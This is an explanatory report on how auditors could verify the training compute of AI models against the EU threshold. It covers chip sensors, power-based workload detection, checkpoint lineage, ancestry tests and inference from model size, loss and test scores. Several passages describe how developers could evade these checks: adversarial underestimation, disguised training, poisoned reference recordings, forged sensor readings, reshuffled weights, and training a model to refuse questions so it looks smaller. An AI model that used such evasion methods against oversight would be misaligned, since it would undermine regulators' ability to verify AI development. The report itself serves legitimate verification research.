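Chips have their own power sensors, which give much more detail than a building's meter. In 2026 a researcher tested whether one could estimate a FLOP count from readings inside a machine, without access to the training code. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that draws at most 25 watts. The researcher ran 21 simulated training jobs and recorded power and memory activity. In each of 200 random trials, the estimator used 14 jobs to calculate the energy used per operation and predicted the FLOP totals of the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the trials the estimate for at least one job was off by more than 10%.

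The second experiment used two V100s, data center chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The researcher tried 91 configurations of a language model and kept the 88 in which both chips were busy at least 80% of the time. The estimator used three signals: power, memory activity and traffic between the chips. It took the total energy, subtracted what idle power, data movement and fixed overhead would use, and divided the rest by the energy per operation. Software that counts the operations in each training step supplied the true totals. The researcher again fitted the estimator on some of the configurations, this time two-thirds, and tested it on the rest.

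| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and chip-to-chip traffic | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using features of all three signals | 10.4% |

The simple estimator was more accurate without the memory and traffic readings. If this held on larger clusters, it would help auditors, who can measure power without connecting anything to the network.

The researcher then tried to make the estimates too low, using at most twice the chip time of an honest run. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% below the true total. An error that large would make a run of 1.6×10^25 FLOP look like the example run's 9.2×10^24. The neural network was the most accurate method on honest runs but the easiest to fool. Another strategy disrupted the program that detects when a job starts and ends, so that it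 counted one run as four. An auditor could avoid that mistake by adding up all the work on a chip over the whole period.

These results don't transfer directly to a frontier training run. The models were small enough to train on two chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and they were trained on random tokens instead of real text. A frontier run uses thousands of chips that often wait for one another. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest operator might falsify, and one person designed both the estimator and the attacks on it. Even with a median error of 10.4%, at least half of the errors would be larger than the 9% undercount that an auditor of the example run has to rule out.

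The limits that Kimpson and colleagues calculated are much wider than the V100 estimator's errors on honest jobs because their formula lets the operator choose both the number format and the values. In the V100 tests, the rough type of job was known and the number format stayed the same. An auditor could use an estimator like the V100 one to catch honest mistakes, but would need much stronger evidence against a developer that had planned its run to distort the estimate.

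### Telling training from other work

Power signals can also help an auditor check the labels in a job log, such as the example developer's label of 11.8 million chip-hours as answering users' questions. This is called workload classification. "Idle" is the easiest label to check, because an A100 with no work drew only 63 to 96 watts in tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a quarter or less of its rated power.

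Training is harder to tell apart from other heavy work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was also usually over 90% accurate when trained on one type of data center chip and tested on another, which matters because developers often change hardware.

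The researchers also wrote 20 families of disguised training jobs and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It detected 92.2% on average, but accuracy on the most difficult workloads was between 43% and 87%. On servers with up to eight chips, it detected almost all training that ran across several chips. Its false-positive rate was about 3%. If that rate held for each chip-hour, the 11.8 million hours of customer work would produce about 350,000 false alarms, so the auditor would have to look for patterns across many readings.

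The method relies on genuine readings from the chips. A cloud provider can use it on a tenant who has no control over the hardware, but a company that owns its chips could forge the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping an external probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, ordinary use of models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

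Training was easiest to recognize during the step that updates the model's weights, which draws less power than the calculations around it because it mostly moves data through memory. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the last figure to at least 98%.

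An auditor could also check whether a GPU's supply current matches the work the developer declared, without modeling what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The detector learned only from examples of declared work, such as answering prompts and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, and during a day of continuous monitoring it detected all 188 hidden episodes after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

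That result depends on the operator running only declared work during the reference recording. If the auditor forgets to record one kind of declared work, the detector raises constant alarms and the auditor will notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. In one test, the alarm threshold was based on 340 short recordings of declared work, and adding 18 recordings of training hid a disguised run completely.

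Putting a probe on each of the example run's 4,096 chips would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a detector that looks for training in the power draw of a whole site. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results in a cycle that takes about a second, and the site's power rises and falls with it. The detector follows this cycle even when its speed drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second, so a utility's 15-minute records would be useless.

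Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only an extreme one worked well, hiding up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In tests with a small model, that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same quality. The extra operations count as training compute, so the example run in this disguise would use about 1.8×10^25 FLOP and cross the EU threshold that the developer was trying to avoid. The detector couldn't tell how large a run was, and other work with a similar cycle could set it off. The site power data came from a model because real measurements at that scale are proprietary.

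All these methods look only for training in the narrow sense, so they would miss the generation of private synthetic data, which the EU also counts toward training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and ordinary use may also become harder to tell apart as they converge. An auditor could use a classifier to find training mislabelled as customer use, but would still need the developer's records to decide which of the remaining work counts.

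These sensors give only coarse readings, which may make companies more willing to accept them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, this coarseness can be an advantage where parties worry most about leaking commercially valuable information.

### Power smoothing

Data centers now have reasons to flatten the signals that these detectors need. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for server racks, reports that an H100's power draw can drop by about 80% almost instantly when the chip switches from calculating to communicating. When tens of thousands of chips do this together, the swings can disturb the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) reports that NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, lists software changes, smoothing on the chips and energy storage in the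 racks as possible remedies. It also points to rules that would limit how much a large customer's demand can oscillate.

Software can smooth the load by giving chips extra work during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes engineers doing this on a large training cluster and reports that the pulses from training were "completely mitigated". The engineers wanted steadier power and had no reason to look for a faint remaining cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector still found training when the operator partly filled the low-power phases. They had no measurements from a real smoothed cluster, so it is unknown whether the detector would find training on one.

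The extra work also uses energy, so meter readings put a looser limit on compute. If the example developer's site used 10% more electricity than its training records implied, the developer could attribute the difference to smoothing, and the auditor would need the software's settings and a test run to check that explanation. Any operations in the filler work don't contribute to the model's capabilities, so a count from chip readings could also exceed the training compute that a developer honestly reports.

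*From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data center power systems, describes software smoothing as only a supplement to other measures, so many sites will probably use hardware as well. EasyRider spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more, which would leave little trace of a one-second cycle outside the rack. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the energy storage and the chips. They also suggest measuring the storage itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with training to flatten the load. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to go there too. For the example run, with four servers to a rack, that would mean metering 128 racks instead of the building's one connection.

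A probe on a chip's own power cable would avoid smoothing by equipment further up the line, but software smoothing changes what the chip does and therefore what the probe records. A detector that compares current with declared work could use a reference recording made with the smoothing software running. None of the chip-level experiments tested this.

Smoothing doesn't hide a site's average power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites research on cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for answering users' requests. A site that stays close to its limit for weeks is therefore more likely to be training, and filler work would make its load look even steadier. But a service answering users' requests at full capacity could look much the same on an hourly record.

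## Checkpoints and model lineage

Bills, job logs and power meters record what a cluster did, but a compute threshold applies to a model. An auditor therefore has to work out the model's lineage, the chain of earlier models and training stages that produced the released weights. After pre-training, developers often continue training on selected data such as code and mathematics (mid-training). Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the software adjusts the weights to favor those that score well. They may also merge several versions of a model or train one model on another's outputs.

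### What a lineage record contains

Checkpoints become audit evidence if the developer also records a hash of each one, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. With each hash, the developer would record the date, the number of training steps so far, the dataset and the settings file. Each stage would also need the hash of the checkpoint it started from, to link it to the previous stage.

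Erben and colleagues would have providers document the cluster used in each phase, the measured utilization, the training time and the architecture, but not which phases belong together. An auditor with only those records could check every phase but would have to trust the developer about how the phases are linked.

Step counts let an auditor compare checkpoints with the job log and the power record. If each step of the example run processed 16 million tokens, the run took about 956,000 steps. The job log shows 1,740 hours of training, so the model completed 10,000 steps roughly every 18 hours. A developer that saved a checkpoint at that interval would have about 96 of them, and their dates should fit the crash in the job log and the dip in the power record. Each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so the full set would fit in 20 terabytes. Storing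 it would cost very little compared with a run worth about $15 million. If the developer also saved the training software's internal state, an auditor could re-run a segment between two checkpoints.

The developer should send the checkpoint hashes to the regulator or a time-stamping service during the run. If it first discloses a hash a year later, the hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the disclosure.

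### Adding up the stages

Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the deployed model's parameters. They would also count computation that creates training data specific to the model's current state, including the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

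Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spent on the project, apart from work that only reduces risks to society. The two approaches treat some links in the chain very differently:

| Link | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merging versions of one base model | Base once, plus each version's own training | All training the developer paid for |
| Combining separately trained models in a mixture of experts | Largest model only | All of the models |
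| Distillation | Teacher's outputs made for this model | Teacher's training as well |
| Reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Count |

Suppose the example developer used another 10^24 FLOP to train each of two specialized versions of its model, then merged them. Counting the base once gives 1.12×10^25 FLOP, but adding the two versions' full totals would give 2.04×10^25. The mixture-of-experts rule is easier to exploit, because ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but they know of no evidence that anyone does and suggest changing the rule if it happens.

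The example developer could also exploit Casper and colleagues' exemption for free, open models. It could publish its pre-trained weights, continue training from them and report only the later work. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the project began.

### The example run's reinforcement learning stage

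Suppose the example run was only the first stage. Two months later the developer loads the final checkpoint and runs reinforcement learning on the same 4,096 chips for about 20 days, which takes 2 million chip-hours. Utilization is 25%, lower than in pre-training:

(2×10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.25 ≈ 1.8×10^24 FLOP

9.2×10^24 + 1.8×10^24 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The model crossed the EU threshold around the ninth day of the new stage. The developer's original figure may have been correct for pre-training, but it no longer applies to the released model.

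The cloud bill would show another 2 million chip-hours without linking them to this model, and the job log might list the work under another team's name. In the invented account of the developer's year, the stage would fit easily into the 9.2 million chip-hours of "experiments and smaller models".

The settings file for the reinforcement learning job names the checkpoint to load, which would link the job to the pre-training run. An auditor should check that this checkpoint has the same hash as the last pre-training checkpoint, and that the job's output has the same hash as the released model. If only the first pair matches, the job may have been a failed experiment, which EU law lets the developer leave out of its reported compute.

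The second pair can also fail to match for an innocent reason. Developers often compress a model before serving it to users, and Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that any change to the weights changes the hash. The auditor could repeat the compression and compare the results, or test statistically whether the two sets of weights are related.

This stage used 16% of the total compute, which is below a cutoff that Erben and colleagues propose. They would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They reason that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten, so errors this small seldom matter. But this model is close to the threshold, and the cutoff would leave out the stage that put it over.

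### Testing for shared ancestry

Developers may have no lineage record, or a false one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60% of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face document no parent. Several tests can detect a relationship from the models themselves, because training starts from random numbers and traces of that starting point remain after later training.

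*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models were trained independently. It compares the order of their hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. Reordering the units doesn't change what a model does, so their order comes from the random starting values. Fine-tuning changes the units' values but normally not their order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same positions. It then calculates the probability that independently trained models would line up this well by chance.

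The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original model's training budget. A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first realigns the units. The second version still detected related models after someone had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact probability.

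Thakur and Khoury compare the products of weight matrices within each layer, after removing a pattern that all trained models of this type share. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) start with the table of numbers that represents each word or word fragment, and look for a rotation or reordering that turns one model's table into the other's. Bin Adil and Aamir combine four kinds of evidence from small samples of the weights.

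If the weights are secret, the auditor can compare the models' answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives models up to 3,000 random prompts and compares the first token each one produces. A model counts as derived from the suspected parent if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with a set of unrelated models.

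| Test | Access needed | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first version | Full weights, same architecture | Found 69 of 69 related pairs | Reordered units |
| Thakur and Khoury | Full weights, same number and width of layers | Perfect separation on two sets of small models | Can't tell parent from child |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | Perfect score on a public benchmark | Some combined disguises may work |
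| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100–300 MB from a 7-billion-parameter model | Found 13 of 13 parents, no false alarms in 107 comparisons | Added layers |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | 90–95% of its positives were correct; it found 80–90% of derived models | Heavy fine-tuning; models trained on similar data |

The perfect scores come from small samples, and Bin Adil and Aamir say theirs means only "no errors at this scale". The prompt-based test was tried on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and not against anyone trying to evade it. It also depends on choosing the unrelated models well. With only four picked at random, fewer than 10% of its positives were correct on the more varied of two benchmarks. Using more prompts also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

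None of these tests measures compute. A test can show that the released model shares an ancestor with the example run's last checkpoint, but the auditor needs the job log to find the 1.8×10^24 FLOP used between that checkpoint and the released model. The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to compute, since a reinforcement learning stage can use most of its compute to generate answers and change the weights only a little.

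Weight-based tests can't detect distillation, because the new model starts from its own random weights. That doesn't matter for the EU threshold, which exempts the teacher's training, but for the wider count that Casper and colleagues want, the auditor would have to look for the teacher in the data records. The same applies to private synthetic data.

A developer might also claim a parent it never used, for example by presenting its own base model as someone else's free one. Showing that two models are related wouldn't expose this if both descend from the same ancestor. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a test meant to tell a direct parent from a more distant relative.

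### The Pangu dispute

Some developers fine-tune a public model and then falsely claim to have trained it themselves, according to Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *Ghost in the Transformer*. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of doing this with Pangu Pro MoE, a newly released mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. The group said Huawei had derived it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, by "upcycling", which means using a smaller model's weights to start a larger one and then continuing to train.

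*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the values were spread in each layer's attention matrices, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others, and compared the resulting curves between models. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models tested fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. The paper also showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled kept a pattern much like its parent's. Critics found a second clue in Huawei's published code, a copyright notice naming the Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025).

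Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code. That code could explain the copyright notice even if the lab copied no weights.

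The correlation is harder to explain away. Zhang and Goldstein later tested the group's method on their benchmark and found it 99.6% accurate. But the method reduces each matrix to one number per layer, and high average accuracy isn't enough to settle a single disputed case. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that the dispute continued in the press with no neutral party able to rerun the analysis.

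Huawei's early checkpoints would have been better evidence than another correlation. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and predicts text no better than chance, while one upcycled from an existing model can already write at the first step. The checkpoints would have shown whether Huawei's claimed 13 trillion tokens of training started from random weights or built on Alibaba's earlier training. HonestAGI's paper also alleged false claims about Huawei's investment in training, according to Pakistan Today's *Huawei denies claims that its Pangu Pro Moe model copied Alibaba's Qwen*.

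### Where one model ends

Even a complete lineage record doesn't settle which point in the chain counts as "the model". Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training and frequent updates make it hard to identify a single training run, and they ask when a modified model becomes a new one. Suppose the example developer had skipped the large reinforcement learning stage and instead released monthly updates of 3×10^23 FLOP each. If the regulator adds each update to the same model, the third one brings the total to 1.01×10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. If it treats each update as a separate model and counts only the compute used for that update, each one is far below the threshold.

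An auditor can avoid part of this problem by identifying a release by the hash of its file on a particular date, then adding up the compute used in every stage that led to it. The count includes a branch only if its weights or private data went into that file. Later updates need a new count.

A new count of training compute requires knowing which earlier models a release builds on. This was one of the details on which OLMo 3 lost credit when Ul Islam and Zaman compared it with OLMo 2. They accepted information from an older report only if developers explicitly stated in the new one that it still applied. A regulator could require the same statement with every update.

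Counting the compute behind one file works less well when a developer releases several models from the same base. Two versions of the example model, each trained with another 5×10^23 FLOP, would each total 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold, although the developer would have used 1.02×10^25 FLOP for the pair. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or whole model families rather than individual models, partly because checking near-identical models one by one would repeat much of the work.

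## What the finished model reveals about its training compute

An auditor can also estimate compute from the model itself, without relying on bills, logs or meters. The weights give its size, and tests show how well it predicts text and answers questions. Researchers have related all of these to training compute, mostly to forecast what a planned run will achieve. An auditor has to work backwards from the finished model, so small errors become large errors in the compute estimate.

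### From size to training tokens

An auditor who has the weights can count the parameters exactly and can measure the operations per token by running the model once under a profiler, a tool that counts operations as the software executes them. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses this method and multiplies the operations per token by the amount of training data. But the weights don't record how many tokens the developer trained on.

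Scaling research suggests a number. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the best predictions from about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20 × P into the short formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

At 20 tokens per parameter, training the example run's 100-billion-parameter model would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the reported figure. The run used 153 tokens per parameter, which is not unusual. A ratio of 20 minimizes the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, but developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run for users.

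| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens per parameter | Estimate from size, FLOP | Documented compute, FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.7×10^24 | 3.1×10^23 | 12× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 39 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.9× too low |
| Example run (invented) | 100 billion | 153 | 1.2×10^24 | 9.2×10^24 | 7.7× too low |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | about 230 | 5.9×10^23 | 6.7×10^24 | 11× too low |
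| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 400 | 1.6×10^23 | 3.3×10^24 | 20× too low |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 1,900 | 7.7×10^21 | 7.2×10^23 | 94× too low |

An auditor who assumes 20 training tokens per parameter would underestimate the tokens used for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model by 1.9× and for its 8-billion-parameter model by 94×, because Meta trained both on about the same amount of text. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate is much better if the auditor counts all 671 billion parameters rather than only those active for each token. This predicts 13.4 trillion tokens, against the true 14.8 trillion, but the same method might not work for the next mixture-of-experts model.

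Since developers now rarely use fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, estimating compute from model size gives a rough floor. At that ratio, a dense model with about 290 billion parameters takes 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer that declared less than 10^25 FLOP for a larger dense model would be implying that it stopped training unusually early, and an auditor could reasonably ask why.

### Estimating size through an interface

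Developers of most leading models don't release the weights or the parameter count. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated models' parameter counts by asking them obscure factual questions. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum the way it can work out the answer to a logic puzzle, so its weights have to store the year. Earlier research suggests that a parameter holds about 2 to 4 bits of such facts.

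Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and asked them of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then hid each model's size in turn and predicted it from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% interval extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

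That error roughly squares when the auditor converts size to compute, because the formula contains P². If the method estimated that the example model had exactly 100 billion parameters, the interval for its compute would run from 1.2×10^23 to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, before allowing for uncertainty about the number of tokens. The score also correlates better with total parameters than with active ones, but training compute depends on the active ones.

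Refusals lower the estimates. Li's method gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 1.3 trillion parameters but Opus 4.8 only 236 billion, which Li attributes to the later model declining more questions. A developer that wanted its model to look small could train it to say "I don't know" more often. The estimates for the largest models rest on two open models with more than a trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

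The method's main advantage is that it goes out of date slowly. Among open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored hardly any better than older ones of the same size. An auditor could also estimate size from a model's price and speed, but Li notes that such estimates have an error of at least a factor of 2 because they depend on guesses about the hardware serving the model.

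### From loss back to compute

The better a model predicts text, the lower its pre-training loss. In 2020 a group of researchers that included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both now at Anthropic, found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

L = k × C^(−a), so C = (k ÷ L)^(1/a)

Loss L falls with training compute C as L = k ÷ C^a, where k depends on the training method and the test text. The exponent a was about 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by only 11%. To estimate compute from loss, the auditor has to raise k ÷ L to the twentieth power, which turns a 1% error in the loss into a 22% error in compute.

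Suppose the example model has a loss of 1.85. On this curve, a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have a loss of 1.842. The auditor would have to measure the loss and know k to well within 0.4% to tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

Even this is optimistic. Some of the next word in any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant to the formula for this, which they put at 1.69, and only the rest of the loss shrinks with more compute. For the example model, the rest is 0.16. The exponent for this part is larger, about 0.15, but a small error in the total loss is a large error in what remains. If the auditor measures a loss that is slightly too high, the compute estimate is too low by these factors:

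| Error in measured loss | Simple power law | With a floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2× | 2.1× |
| 2% | 1.5× | 4× |
| 5% | 2.7× | 21× |

Errors of a few percent are easy to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity score changes with the test data and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The auditor also needs the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the developer may never release that version.

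Finding k is even harder, because training methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data cut the compute needed for a given score on a set of easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, an auditor using a 2019 curve would overestimate the compute of a 2025 model by a factor of about 44. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the factor for a large model could be quite different.

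*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses the inversion more modestly, to make models trained in different ways comparable. It replaces each model's FLOP with the least compute that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann's laws. A wasteful developer will have used more than that, and one with better methods may have used less.

### From test scores

A model can be tested without access to its weights, and many scores are available for comparison. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI fitted scores against training compute for 11 families of models. When he predicted the average score on a set of difficult tasks for models with ten times more compute, he was off by about 6 percentage points. For single tasks the average error was 18 points.

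Capability tracks training compute most closely among models that one developer trained in the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that, within such a family, a combined ability score rises linearly with the logarithm of training FLOP, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit), though the line differs between families. An auditor could therefore check a new model against the developer's earlier ones, provided that the developer reported the earlier figures honestly and trained the new model the same way.

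The spread is much wider across developers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,000 more models. Among models without post-training, a model scored lower than the one with the next-lower training compute about 30% of the time. They got a much more regular curve from the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this upper limit was 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The limit barely changed over time on most of their tests but kept rising in mathematics.

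The curves also flatten at the top, where models trained with very different amounts of compute get nearly the same score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

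Even with a better scale, compute figures are still missing. Epoch AI said in a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it had much less FLOP data for closed models, especially recent ones. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, likewise had to leave out top performers such as OpenAI's o1. A regression on known compute therefore uses mostly open models, and an auditor would have to extrapolate to the closed models that regulators care about most.

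### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A power law predicts a slowing decline instead, because each further multiplication of compute lowers loss by less.

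An auditor who tried to infer OpenAI's compute from these slopes would get implausible results. With a starting loss of 0.9 and the exponent of 0.05, the earlier slope implies that compute grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the later slope implies 45. The exponent for OpenAI's code may be different, so the auditor might adjust it until the earlier slope matches the growth in pre-training compute across the industry, which Epoch AI estimates at four to five times a year. The later slope would then imply a 100,000-fold increase in a single year.

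Better algorithms and data could explain the break. A more ordinary explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused compute in quick succession. If so, compute caused part of the fall, and the industry's growth rate was the wrong one to use for OpenAI's earlier period. Either explanation fits the loss record, so an auditor would also need the chip-hours.

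Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that part of the break could be an artifact of the test, because developers now train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the choice between code, web text and other data made little difference for 19 open models, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that check on OpenAI's models.

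### Capability without much compute

Reinforcement learning can raise test scores without lowering pre-training loss, so a high score doesn't imply a low loss. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on the hardest GPQA questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning.

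A later OpenAI model shows how much this can distort a regression. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year on that index, while pre-training compute has grown four to five times a year. An auditor who used those trends to convert the score gap into compute would conclude that o3 took six to eight times as much as GPT-4o. Even if OpenAI had used as much compute for o3's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, o3 would have taken only about twice as much as GPT-4o.

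Any such calibration also goes out of date. Ivanov modelled the index scores of the 19 open models as a function of their loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. If trends are matched in the same way, an auditor using a year-old calibration would overestimate compute by a factor of nearly two.

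Distillation can also make a model score far higher than expected from its countable compute, even when its developer's report is accurate, because the EU leaves the teacher's training out of the count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Tools raise scores too but add no training compute, so an auditor should test models without them.

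### Picking models for a closer look

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track particular levels of ability. Epoch AI takes a similar view. A regulator could do the same with test scores by taking the 20 highest-scoring models and checking whether each developer has notified the Commission. This doesn't require a precise compute estimate. Even if Nesov's guess of 7.3×10^25 FLOP for pre-training the Opus 4 models were seven times too high, the true figure would still exceed the EU threshold.

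The upper limits that Zhang and colleagues measured would help with models further down the list. If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and its model scores 60% on GPQA, well above the limit of 42%, the regulator has a reason to ask why. There may well be an innocent explanation, such as reasoning training, distillation or a better recipe, but the developer should have records of it. Knowledge tests are a better basis for this question than mathematics tests, because models score close to the limit on them even before post-training, while post-training raises mathematics scores much more.

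None of these inferences is nearly precise enough to show which side of the EU threshold the example run falls on. The run is 9% away from the threshold, and Li's size estimates alone are typically off by a factor of 1.5.

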